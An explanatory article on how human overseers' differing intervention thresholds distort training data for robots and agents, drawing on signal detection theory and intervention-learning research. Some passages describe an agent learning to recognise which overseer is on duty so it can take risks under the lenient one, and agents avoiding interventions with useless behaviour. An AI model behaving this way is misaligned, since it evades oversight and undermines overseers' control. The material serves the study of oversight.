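# Inconsistent Intervention Thresholds Among Human Overseers in Agent Training

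## What an intervention threshold is and how interventions become training data

An intervention threshold is how risky a situation must seem to a machine's human overseer before they step in. Overseers often watch robot arms, self-driving cars under test, and software agents that write code or use websites. They can intervene by stopping the machine, taking control of it or refusing an action it proposes. Developers record these interventions and train the machine on them so that it needs fewer the next time. The difficulty is that overseers have different thresholds.

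Suppose two careful overseers watch a warehouse robot roll toward a shelf that both can see. One presses the stop button when the robot is two metres away, while the other waits until it is half a metre away. A robot that learns from both overseers gets conflicting examples of when to stop, and if nobody records who pressed the button, it may learn a stopping distance that neither overseer would choose.

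Real operators differ in this way. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same four pre-recorded runs of a tracked robot exploring tunnels in a simulator. Each participant could intervene once per run, by giving the robot a new waypoint, which ended the run. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with a reference moment, ten seconds after the robot got stuck at a failure point they had built into the map. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who came closer to the reference moment. Everyone saw the same run until they intervened, so the gap comes from differences between the people. The size of the gap is less certain, because only five participants were experienced and the statistical test treated the 108 runs as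 separate observations although each person supplied four of them, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

### Evidence, criterion and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which radar researchers helped to develop in the 1940s and 1950s, is the standard way to describe such judgments. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) summarize it in *Beyond detection rate*. In the simplest case, a situation is either dangerous or safe, and the overseer must judge which from a single number x. This number sums up how dangerous things look, based on evidence such as the distance to the shelf, the speed, and perhaps a wobble in the steering. Dangerous situations tend to produce higher values of x than safe ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The overseer sets a criterion c and intervenes when x exceeds it. Intervening in a dangerous situation is a hit, and intervening in one that would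 have ended safely anyway is a false alarm. Failing to intervene in a dangerous situation is a miss. Because x rises as the robot approaches the shelf, an overseer with a lower criterion stops it sooner.

Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions, measured in units of their spread. It expresses how well the overseer tells danger from safety, wherever the criterion sits. An analyst can estimate it from two observed rates:

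d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Take a strict overseer who stops 84% of dangerous approaches and 16% of safe ones, and a lenient overseer who stops 67% and 6%. Both come out at d′ = 2. They see equally well and differ only in criterion, which is 1 for the strict overseer and about 1.55 for the lenient one if x is zero for the average safe approach.

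A third overseer has a poor view of the floor and stops 69% of dangerous approaches and 31% of safe ones. On hits alone, this person looks much like the lenient overseer, but the false alarms bring d′ down to 1. Skinner and Giesbrecht criticize decades of vigilance research on the same grounds, because a falling detection rate cannot show whether people have moved their criterion or lost sensitivity. Counting false alarms does not help if they were close to zero from the start, since they have no room to fall. False alarms are also hard to identify outside a simulator, because once the overseer has stopped the robot, nobody sees how the run would have ended.

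### The threshold that follows from costs

Where should the criterion sit? Decision theory answers in terms of judged risk, p, the overseer's probability that the situation will end badly if nobody acts. Stopping the robot is a mistake only if the situation was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Stopping becomes the cheaper choice once p reaches

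p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version of this threshold for any two-way classification. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the short form above, which assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. The formula still holds when a justified stop has a cost, as long as we subtract that cost from the cost of a miss.

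Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9. Then p* = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. At a judged risk of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 for stopping and 1.8 for waiting, so the overseer should stop the robot even though four out of five such stops would be unnecessary. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Losses of 10 and 90 would give the same threshold because only their ratio matters.

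Suppose the lenient overseer puts the cost of a miss at 3, perhaps because somebody else pays for broken stock. The threshold rises to 0.25. At a judged risk of 0.2, stopping still has an expected cost of 0.8, but waiting now has an expected cost of only 0.6, so the lenient overseer should let the robot carry on. The two overseers agree on the risk and make opposite decisions, and both are correct given their own costs. A developer who treats their disagreement as noise around a single right answer has assumed, usually without saying so, that everybody's costs are the same.

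The threshold p* applies to judged risk, whereas the criterion c applies to raw evidence. Getting from one to the other takes one more ingredient, which is how common danger is. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the expected value of any criterion as a function of the payoffs, the base rate of danger and the overlap of the two distributions. For bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is

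c = d′/2 + [ln((1 − b)/b) − ln(C_miss/C_FA)] / d′

where b is the share of situations that the overseer takes to be dangerous. With d′ = 2 and b = 0.1, a cost ratio of 9 gives c = 1 and a ratio of 3 gives c = 1.55, the values for the strict and lenient overseers above. Rarer danger pushes c up, which matters for the laboratory experiments discussed later.

### Four sources of inconsistency

Costs are only one reason overseers act differently. The table applies the formula to four invented overseers, who each place the criterion optimally given what they want, believe and can see. In every row, 10% of approaches are in fact dangerous.

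| Overseer | Cost of false alarm : miss | Believed share of dangerous approaches | d′ | Dangerous approaches stopped | Safe approaches stopped | All approaches stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 : 9 | 10% | 2 | 84% | 16% | 23% |
| Lenient | 1 : 3 | 10% | 2 | 67% | 6% | 12% |
| Trusting | 1 : 9 | 2% | 2 | 56% | 3% | 9% |
| Poor view | 1 : 9 | 10% | 1 | 69% | 31% | 35% |

Strict and lenient overseers differ in the costs they assign to mistakes. Costs can also change from one scene to the next for a single person. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a counter, where people are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Giving all overseers the same list of costs may not remove the differences between them. Lynn and colleagues note that people in signal detection experiments do not easily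 adapt their criterion to the payoffs the experimenter sets, and suggest that personal attitudes to risk explain part of the variation.

*Different beliefs about the agent* explain the trusting overseer, who has the same costs, eyesight and threshold of 0.1 as the strict overseer but thinks that only one approach in fifty goes wrong. The trusting overseer therefore judges the risk to be lower on the same evidence. Jiang and colleagues use this explanation for their experienced operators, who knew the robot and gave it more time to recover. Someone who sees only when the button was pressed can't distinguish this patience from a higher threshold. But a belief, unlike a cost, can be wrong, and the trusting overseer in the table misses 44% of the dangers because of a mistaken estimate. A developer could correct it by showing the overseer the robot's record.

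*Different perception* covers differences in camera angle, eyesight, video lag and skill at reading the scene. The overseer with the poor view weighs mistakes the same way as the strict overseer and holds the same beliefs, but stops about twice as many safe approaches. A colleague would probably attribute the extra stops to caution rather than to the bad camera that causes them.

*Random variation* remains even when an overseer's beliefs, view of the situation and weighing of errors stay the same. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* explains that the same stimulus does not produce the same internal reading each time an observer encounters it. An overseer with a perfectly steady criterion can therefore stop the robot in one run and let it pass in an identical one. If a situation's average evidence lies exactly on the criterion, the overseer stops the robot half the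 time. The criterion can also shift, for instance with fatigue. Asking one person repeatedly and averaging the answers reduces this kind of inconsistency, but averaging over people who weigh errors differently only produces a compromise between them.

A training log usually contains something like the table's last column, along with the moments when people intervened. Nobody could tell from 12% and 9% that one overseer minds collisions less and the other has misjudged the robot.

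### How a learner uses interventions

Several families of methods train agents on such logs. *UniIntervene++* (2026) briefly surveys them and notes that they generally let the operator decide when to step in. They differ in what they extract from that decision, and therefore in where they assume a single fixed threshold.

The most direct approach is to copy the correction. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human driver takes the wheel when the car leaves the "permitted set", the states the driver judges safe. The driver steers the car back and then returns control. The method adds only the driver's actions during the takeover to the training data. Its mathematics uses one fixed permitted set, belonging to one expert. The method also derives a warning level for the finished system. The learner consists of several neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measures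 its uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues log this uncertainty at each takeover and set the warning level to the average of the last quarter of the log. This is reasonable for one steady driver, but if two drivers took turns, the average would generally lie between their levels.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) also train the robot to imitate human corrections, in tasks such as putting a pod into a coffee machine, but they keep the robot's own actions as training data too. They draw equal-sized batches from the human and robot data, which gives extra weight to the corrections, which are usually scarcer. They again model the human's decision to step in as a single function of the state. If several people contributed, those who intervened most would supply most of the data in the human batches.

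Another family of methods penalises whatever the learner did just before an intervention and ignores how well the human corrects it. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the learner a reward of −1 for the step that led to an intervention and 0 for every other step, then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to collect more reward. They argue that people notice mistakes more easily than they fix them. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has shown the car very little about good driving, but has marked the preceding seconds as bad. The learner therefore learns from the timing of interventions. Their simulated expert steps in with a high probability, such as 95%, whenever the expert's own action is better than the learner's by more than a margin δ, which stays fixed throughout training. When Luo and colleagues replaced this rule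 with interventions at random moments, the average score on a task with a simulated robot hand fell from 78 to 35, though on a hopping robot it fell only from 109 to 91. Random timing is a much cruder fault than a difference in margin between two people, so these figures show that timing matters but not how much ordinary disagreement would lower scores.

A developer can also train a substitute for the overseer. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learning agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over from the person. In Pong and Space Invaders the agent caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001. The overseer decides what counts as a catastrophe,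 and the method records a yes or no for each action, so the overseer has to apply one consistent threshold. This was easy in the experiments because two of the researchers did the overseeing and had defined the catastrophes beforehand, such as the paddle moving too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. Outside a game, overseers would have to decide what counts as a catastrophe while they worked.

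Finally, a learner can treat a lack of intervention as approval. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, assume that whatever the robot does without human intervention is "good enough". Their learner assigns each action a cost score, and training pushes the score below a fixed number B for actions the human let pass and above B for actions just before a takeover. The overseer's threshold therefore affects nearly all the data, since a lenient overseer's data labels as acceptable some behaviour that a strict one would have stopped. Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold of a simulated expert and found that learning went best at an intermediate level. A very strict expert took over so often that the learner saw few of its own mistakes, while a very passive one taught it almost nothing. In another experiment, the simulated expert gave very different scores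 to scenes that looked alike, and the learner's performance stopped improving early. Spencer and colleagues told their human expert to intervene as consistently as possible and left differences between experts to future work.

Korkmaz and Bıyık read silence more finely, by modelling the decision to step in:

probability of intervening = Φ(value of the human's action − value of the action the human expects from the robot − k)

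Φ is the cumulative normal curve and k is the effort of stepping in. The formula includes stakes, beliefs about the robot and random variation, so it describes an overseer more fully than the other methods here do. But it still describes one person, with a single k and a single set of beliefs about the robot for each round of training.

Recent evidence casts doubt on every version that ties the threshold to the present moment. *Q-OIL* (2026) compares states in which real people took over with states in which they did not, and reports that the robot's next action was about equally good in both, relative to the best available action. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two much better, with people taking over after the robot had stalled or regressed. A threshold is still compatible with this finding if the evidence x summarizes the last several seconds. But a learner that sees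 only the current state will then get opposite labels for the same state, even when all the labels come from one perfectly consistent overseer.

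## A worked example: pooling the interventions of a strict and a lenient overseer

Pooled data combine interventions from several overseers or periods without recording who intervened or when. An invented example with two overseers, each with a fixed threshold, shows how such data can mislead a learner.

A warehouse robot makes 200 runs. In each run, the risk of a collision if nobody acts climbs from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, and both overseers judge that risk correctly. The strict overseer watches 100 of the runs and stops the robot as soon as the risk reaches 0.3. The lenient overseer watches the other 100 and waits until it reaches 0.6. Every stop ends the run. By the cost formula above, the strict overseer treats a miss as about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and the lenient one treats it as two-thirds as bad. The lenient overseer's threshold could make sense if the boxes are soft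 and every stop halts the packing line.

| Risk | Visits under the strict overseer | Visits under the lenient overseer | Interventions | Pooled intervention rate per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The learner gets the total number of visits at each level and the last column. If these figures came from one person, that person would stop the robot half the time at a risk of 0.3, never at 0.4 or 0.5, and always at 0.6, but neither overseer behaves this way. The pattern comes from differences in exposure, meaning how often a given overseer gets to judge a given kind of situation. The strict overseer would have stopped every run at 0.4 but never saw one get that far. Only the lenient overseer's runs reach 0.4 and 0.5, so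 the zeros there reflect one person's judgment, while the 50% at 0.3 averages both overseers' judgments.

A classifier that imitates these decisions, as the Blocker did in the Atari experiments, would object less often at 0.4 than at 0.3. An agent trained under it could learn to move quickly through 0.3 into the more dangerous region beyond. A learner that treats silence as approval would count 200 approvals and no objections at 0.4 and 0.5.

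A developer who notices the gap may reasonably require that the chance of an intervention never fall as risk rises. The usual way to enforce this is isotonic regression, which replaces consecutive rates that violate the order with their average, weighted by visits. Here it merges the three levels from 0.3 to 0.5, which contain 100 interventions in 400 visits, and gives each a rate of 25%. The fitted rates are then 0, 0, 25%, 25%, 25% and 100%. If the developer forbids every level with a rate of at least 50%, the limit is 0.6, the lenient overseer's threshold. The strict overseer has no effect on the limit, despite watching half the runs and making half the interventions.

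The pooled cut-off matches the lenient overseer's because each lenient run adds three visits to the merged block, while each strict run adds only one. The strict overseer would have to watch at least 75% of the runs before the cut-off moved down to 0.3. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that analysts often fit to yes-or-no data, gives a different cut-off on the same 900 visits. It crosses 50% at a risk of about 0.51, which neither overseer would have chosen.

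### Recovering the two thresholds

The developer can still recover the true split from the pooled table by calculating the share of all runs that would have ended by 0.5. The rate at 0.5 is how often somebody stepped in among only the runs that got that far. To find the share of all runs, the developer multiplies the chances of no intervention at each step up to that point and subtracts the product from one.

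Every run gets past 0.1 and 0.2. Half get past 0.3. All of those get past 0.4 and 0.5, so the share still going is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. At 0.6 it drops to zero. This correctly implies that half of the runs had a threshold of 0.3 and the other half 0.6. Medical statisticians use the same calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, to work out survival times when some patients leave a trial early.

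The calculation works here because the example meets demanding conditions. Every run starts below both thresholds and passes through each risk level in order. If the robot could jump from 0.2 to 0.5, a stop at 0.5 would show only that the overseer's threshold is above 0.2. The overseers also intervene as soon as the risk reaches their threshold, and the log includes the visits at which they did not intervene. A developer who saves only the interventions will not have a record of those visits.

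The calculation also requires that runs ending on their own do so for reasons unrelated to who is watching. Suppose the lenient overseer works the quiet shift, and half of the runs on that shift finish safely at 0.2. The log would then contain 150 visits and 100 stops at 0.3, and the calculation would attribute two-thirds of the runs to the strict overseer.

Even when all the conditions hold, the developer learns only what share of runs was overseen at each threshold, and nothing about the individual overseers. One strict overseer with 100 runs looks the same in the pooled log as ten equally strict overseers with 10 runs each. To estimate a particular person's threshold, the developer needs a log that identifies who oversaw each run.

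### How the rota sets the constraint

So far the robot has had nothing to gain from taking risks. Suppose now that it can earn a reward of 0.6 for saving time by taking a shortcut where the risk peaks at 0.5. On the long route, the risk never exceeds 0.2 and the robot earns nothing extra. Each intervention carries a penalty of 1, as in RLIF, the method described earlier that learns only from the timing of interventions. For simplicity, an overseer who stops the robot on the shortcut checks the aisle and then lets it finish, so the robot earns the 0.6 whether or not it is stopped.

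Only the strict overseer objects to the shortcut. If the two overseers work equal shifts and the robot can't tell who is on duty, the expected loss from taking the shortcut is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. That leaves a net gain of 0.1, so the robot takes it. If the strict overseer works 70% of the shifts, the expected loss rises to 0.7 and the robot goes the long way round. The robot's behaviour changes when the strict overseer's share of shifts passes 60%, even though neither overseer's judgement has changed. Whoever draws up the rota therefore also sets the safety limit, probably without knowing it. If a stop cancelled the reward as well, the tipping point would move to 37.5%.

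The pooled penalty is also flat between the two overseers' thresholds. If they work equal shifts, routes that peak at 0.3 and 0.5 both have an expected penalty of 0.5. Once crossing the strict overseer's threshold is worthwhile for the robot, the penalty gives it no reason to stay close to that threshold.

Suppose next that the robot can tell who is watching, perhaps from the time of day or the camera angle. It then learns two constraints, each correct for one overseer, and takes the shortcut only on the lenient overseer's shifts. With equal shifts, its average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per run, so training will favour using any clue to the overseer's identity. This is the right outcome if each overseer is in charge of a different part of the warehouse and may set the rules there. If they are responsible for the same shelves, the robot has only learned to take more risks when the lenient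 overseer is watching.

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they pool preference labels. Annotators usually pick the better of two responses, and the developer fits one score per response to all the choices together. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that if the labels depend on something missing from the data, such as who gave them, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the idealised case, in which comparisons are unlimited and each response can be given any score. The fit then ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative.

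Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most annotators rank A first. Without C, A would win. The result depends on which alternatives are in the data, much as the warehouse limit depends on who was present at which level of risk. Halpern and colleagues also point out that strong optimisation can turn a small gap between two scores into a large change in behaviour, and the robot's switch at 60% of shifts is an extreme case.

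### One overseer who drifts

A single overseer could produce the same pooled table. Suppose one person watches all 200 runs, stopping the robot at 0.3 in the first 100 and, after months without an accident, at 0.6 in the last 100. This is threshold drift, a change over time in one overseer's intervention threshold. The visits, interventions and rates are the same as before, so multiplying the chances of no intervention gives the same answer.

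The two explanations call for different responses. If two overseers weigh collisions differently, somebody with authority over the warehouse ought to settle the disagreement. If a single overseer's threshold moved, the response depends on why. The later runs are worse evidence if the overseer was tired, and the developer may want to discard them. But if the overseer had learned that the robot usually recovers by itself, those runs are better evidence than the earlier ones. A learner that keeps training and favours recent data will end up with the later threshold in both cases. Dates in the log would show that the threshold changed, but not why.

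A sudden change in threshold leaves a visible gap in the table, but gradual drift may not. If the overseer spends 50 runs at each of the thresholds 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the pooled intervention rates from 0.3 upwards are 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. These rates look like those of one slightly unpredictable person who becomes more likely to step in as the danger grows. Four steady overseers with those thresholds and equal shifts would produce the same rates, so a smooth rise is not evidence that the interventions came from a consistent judge.

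### The general case

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse what an agent learns when its aim is to avoid being stopped. They describe an overseer by a function φ(s, a), the probability of an intervention when the agent takes action a in state s. A policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions, determines how often the agent visits each pair of state and action. Writing d(s, a) for that visit frequency, with later steps counting for less, the expected rate of interventions is

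I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

This is linear in the visit frequencies, so if the agent halves its visits to a situation and spends that time in situations where nobody objects, it halves the interventions that the original situation causes.

If the agent may randomise between actions, the visit frequencies it can achieve form a solid with flat sides, and a linear quantity is always lowest on a corner, an edge or a whole side of that solid. Pronovost and colleagues call the part where interventions are lowest the minimal-intervention face. All the policies on it avoid interventions equally well, so the agent cannot choose between them from the interventions alone. An overseer who steps in at every departure from the best action shrinks the face to a single policy, whereas one who objects to only one action in one state leaves a very large face with many useless policies on it. Pronovost and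 colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in true task reward between two policies on the face.

Their analysis has one overseer. Extending it to several takes only a little algebra, which is not in their paper. Let overseer i be on duty for a share wᵢ of the runs, regardless of what the agent is doing, and let the agent have no way of telling who is there. The expected rate of interventions becomes a weighted sum:

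I(d) = w₁ I₁(d) + w₂ I₂(d) + …

Suppose some policy triggers no interventions from any overseer. Its total is zero, which is the minimum because no term in the sum can be negative, and any other policy with a total of zero must also trigger no interventions. An agent whose only objective is to avoid interventions therefore satisfies the strictest overseer, even if that overseer works only one shift in a hundred. In the warehouse, such a robot never lets the risk rise above 0.2, however the shifts are divided. If one overseer is strict about speed and another about distance, the robot satisfies the first on speed and the second on distance.

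The result changes if no policy can satisfy both overseers. Suppose the robot has to use one of two corridors. One overseer always stops it in the left corridor, where there is glass on the shelves, and the other always stops it in the right corridor, where people walk. The robot then always uses the corridor where the overseer who objects works fewer shifts, and doesn't alternate to divide the interventions between them. If the first overseer is on duty 60% of the time, the robot always goes right, and the second overseer has to stop it on every run during their shifts. If that share falls to 40%, it always goes left.

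The weights also matter when the agent's objective includes anything else, such as the reward for the shortcut. Whether the strictest overseer can rule out an action alone or only influence the outcome therefore depends as much on the learning method as on the overseers.

These formulas use the visit frequencies the agent would have if nobody cut its runs short, but the log contains only the shortened runs. Pronovost and colleagues handle this by treating a stop as a break in the recording, after which the agent still estimates the value of the state it had reached. In a test, they instead treated stops as the end of the run and set the penalty for an intervention to zero. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success at the task collapsed, because a run that ends early loses all the reward that might have followed. A developer who treats stops as endings therefore gives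 the strict overseer more influence than the penalty of 1 suggests.

### Strict and lenient overseers in simulation

Interventions don't determine which policy within the face the agent should choose, so another criterion is needed. RLIF in effect gives the agent no reason to prefer one intervention-free policy to another. Pronovost and colleagues propose an alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which starts from a policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task, such as one trained to imitate human demonstrations. RIFT penalises interventions as well as departures from this prior policy, with the penalty for departures weighted by ω. As ω shrinks towards zero, the agent settles on the policy closest to the prior among those that trigger no intervention.

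The pull towards the prior counts as an additional objective, so it can weaken the strictest overseer's veto. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, the prior is equally likely to choose the shortcut or the long way round, and only a strict overseer who works 1% of the shifts objects to the shortcut. The odds of taking the shortcut are then e^(−0.01/ω) to 1. With ω = 0.001, which Pronovost and colleagues used for a simulated moon lander, the odds are about 1 in 22,000. With ω = 0.01, which they used for two simulated robots, the agent takes the shortcut 27% of the time. Their tasks involve many steps and continuous movements, so these figures do not apply to them directly, but they show how much a rarely present overseer's veto can depend on a setting that looks like a technical detail.

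Their main tests vary how lenient the overseer is. A policy that had mastered each task acted as the expert, using the same kind of margin rule as the simulated expert in RLIF. For the moon lander, they set the margin to 1, 3 and 5, with 5 the most lenient. RLIF did well when interventions were highly informative and got worse as the overseer became more lenient, while RIFT improved on its starting policy throughout. In a test with a running robot, RLIF produced a policy that bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, which was enough to avoid interventions.

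In another experiment, the overseer intervened only when the lander was close to the ground and descending too fast. The RLIF agent responded by staying away from the ground, while the RIFT agent learned to land. A stricter version of the rule prohibited descent speeds that the expert itself used. The RIFT agent still landed, descending more slowly than either the expert or its own starting policy, and sometimes circled back for another attempt. An overseer who is stricter than the task requires can still teach the agent something useful, provided the agent already has some idea of the task.

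Other tests added delays and random errors to the interventions on the moon lander:

| Interventions | Success rate, RLIF | Success rate, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Unwarranted stop in 90% of full-length runs | 67% | 91% |
| Unwarranted stop in 99% of full-length runs | 59% | 61% |
| Overseer misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

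The RLIF figures are rough, with margins of error of up to 24 percentage points for the noisy overseers. Missed stops only shrink the average penalty, whereas an unwarranted stop ends the run, so what would have followed is never observed. By the lenient overseer's standard, every stop at 0.3 in the warehouse is unwarranted, and it prevents observation of 0.4 and 0.5. But the noise in these tests is random, while the strict overseer stops the robot at 0.3 every time. The robot can learn to avoid a penalty that always falls in the same place, so robustness to random errors does not imply robustness to a consistent disagreement between overseers.

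RIFT is only as good as its prior. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains more than one pattern of visits, any fixed way of choosing among them will be wrong for some task. They also built a prior that contained no information beyond the interventions themselves. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. All the overseers in their tests were simulated, and each training run had a single intervention rule, so the results show what an agent learns from a strict or a lenient overseer alone, but not from a mixture of the two.

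### Learning constraints from mixed experts

Experiments that do mix people with different standards come from a neighbouring field, in which algorithms infer constraints from demonstrations. If the shortest path to the goal crosses an area that the experts always walk around, the algorithm treats the area as forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between experts who obey the same constraint but want different things and experts who obey different constraints. The strict and the lenient overseer belong to the second group.

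Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (2023), studied experts with different constraints when most methods assumed a single shared one. Their algorithm receives unlabelled demonstrations and the number of expert types. It estimates which situations each type tends to visit, assigns each demonstration to the type that fits it best, and infers a separate constraint for each group. It then trains a policy for each type and repeats the process until the policies reproduce the demonstrations. The algorithm assigns demonstrations as a whole because different experts often behave identically for long stretches, as the two warehouse overseers do until the risk reaches 0.3.

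Qiao and colleagues first tested the algorithm on small grid maps with two or three types of expert. Two comparison methods that fitted a single constraint to the mixture recovered the constraint of only one type. The next tests used simulated walking and swimming robots, each in two types that moved in opposite directions, forwards or backwards, and had opposite forbidden zones. On a running robot called Half-Cheetah, the single-constraint methods broke the first type's constraint in every run and the second type's in 50% and 67% of runs. The new algorithm broke neither constraint on Half-Cheetah, but it had violations in 55% and 28% of runs for the two types of swimmer. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the demonstrations in the first round, the algorithm recovered from the error.

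Their most realistic test is also the most similar to the two-overseer example. It uses recordings of drivers on German motorways, divided into those who keep at least 20 metres from other cars and those who keep at least 40. In four settings, the policy for the first group always stayed more than 20 metres away, and the policy for the second mostly stayed more than 40. The test was preliminary, and they did not report results for a single-constraint method on the same data.

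In principle, a method that infers hard limits from pooled demonstrations will settle on the most lenient limit. If one driver follows at 20 metres, the limit must allow 20 metres, even if the other driver always stays further back. An agent that learns from pooled interventions, and avoids all of them, ends up with the strictest limit instead. The same two people could therefore teach an agent different limits depending on whether it learns from their driving or their supervision.

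When the experts share a constraint, pooling seems to do much less harm. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of grass, rocks and water in which water is forbidden to everyone. One expert likes grass and the other likes rocks. Each supplies ten demonstrations, which the researchers shuffle together without labels. Their method, MOCI, estimates how likely each demonstration is to come from each type of expert and what each type prefers. It then forbids any square that no expert visited and whose removal makes the demonstrations more probable.

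On a five-by-five grid, the constraints MOCI inferred had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. Most of this improvement must come from something other than modelling two types, because MOCI did almost as well when Shah and colleagues ran it with only one type on the same pooled demonstrations. Over 50 repetitions, the average error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a small difference compared with the variation between repetitions. The two-type version did explain the demonstrations slightly better, which makes sense because the experts differ in their preferences and share only the constraint.

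MOCI also marked several harmless squares as forbidden because neither expert had any reason to go there. With interventions, gaps in the data cause the opposite error. In the warehouse, levels 0.4 and 0.5 looked safe because the strict overseer was absent at those levels. MOCI could not represent the warehouse rota either, since it handles only absolute prohibitions and assumes that everybody shares them. It also requires the number of expert types in advance, which a developer with an anonymous log will rarely know.

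All of these experiments use demonstrations, not interventions. Liu and colleagues note that people must be able to operate a system to demonstrate its use, but not to supervise it. Even when someone can do both, their demonstrations and interventions may imply different preferences. For example, a driver who likes to keep 40 metres from the car in front may, as a passenger, say nothing until the gap has closed to 20.

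## Laboratory experiments on fatigue and on dangers that become rare

The warehouse log could show that an overseer's threshold had moved from 0.3 to 0.6, but not why. Laboratory experiments can get closer to the reason because the experimenter controls what people see and how often. In much of this work, people monitor a display for rare signals over a long watch. They catch fewer signals as time goes on, and the decline sometimes appears within five minutes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley note in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that hundreds of laboratory studies have reproduced it.

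An overseer who misses more dangers at the end of a shift may want stronger evidence before acting, may have become worse at telling danger from safety, or may have stopped paying attention.

### Three reasons for missing more on a long watch

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 99 young adults. Their earlier conference abstract, *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (2020), describes the task. For 20 minutes, participants judged whether the gap between two dots was wider than a standard. The researchers varied the gap, so some signals were obvious and others were barely wider than the standard. They plotted how often people said yes at each gap width, which gives an S-shaped "psychometric curve". They then compared the curve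 for the first four minutes with the curve for the last four. Four minutes contain too few signals to fit a curve for one person, so they used a statistical model that combines data from all participants.

A curve is necessary because a hit rate and a false alarm rate are only two numbers, and the overseer may have changed in more than two ways. Gyles and colleagues describe a model in which people either attend and judge the evidence, or lapse and guess. In the notation used earlier, it becomes

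probability of stopping = λg + (1 − λ) × Φ((x − c) / σ)

Here λ is the share of situations in which attention has lapsed, g is the chance that an inattentive overseer steps in anyway, c is the criterion, and σ is the noise in the overseer's reading of the evidence x. Raising the criterion shifts the whole curve sideways. More noise means lower sensitivity and makes the curve flatter. Lapses lower the curve's maximum, because an inattentive overseer can miss even an unmistakable danger.

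The table applies the formula to an invented overseer. The changes are large so they are easy to see. The inattentive overseer never intervenes during a lapse.

| State of the overseer | Looks fairly safe (1 below the original criterion) | Borderline | Looks fairly dangerous (1 above) | Obvious danger (3 above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 16% | 50% | 84% | almost 100% |
| Criterion raised by 1 | 2% | 16% | 50% | 98% |
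| Noise doubled | 31% | 50% | 69% | 93% |
| Inattentive 20% of the time | 13% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

The noisy and the inattentive overseer are almost impossible to tell apart on fairly dangerous scenes. But the noisy overseer also stops many scenes that look safe, while the inattentive one misses many obvious dangers.

Of these three changes, only a moved criterion can be threshold drift. An overseer who perceives risk less clearly, or whose attention has lapsed, may still want to step in at the same level of risk as before.

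The three changes also spoil training data in different ways. A raised criterion removes the stops from borderline situations and leaves most of the obvious ones, so the learner picks up a clear but more permissive limit. Extra noise produces wrong labels in both directions around an unchanged limit, which a learner could still find with enough data. Lapses remove stops from all kinds of situations, including the worst. This is especially harmful if the learner treats the absence of a stop as approval, because a fifth of the obvious dangers in the last row would then enter its data as acceptable behaviour.

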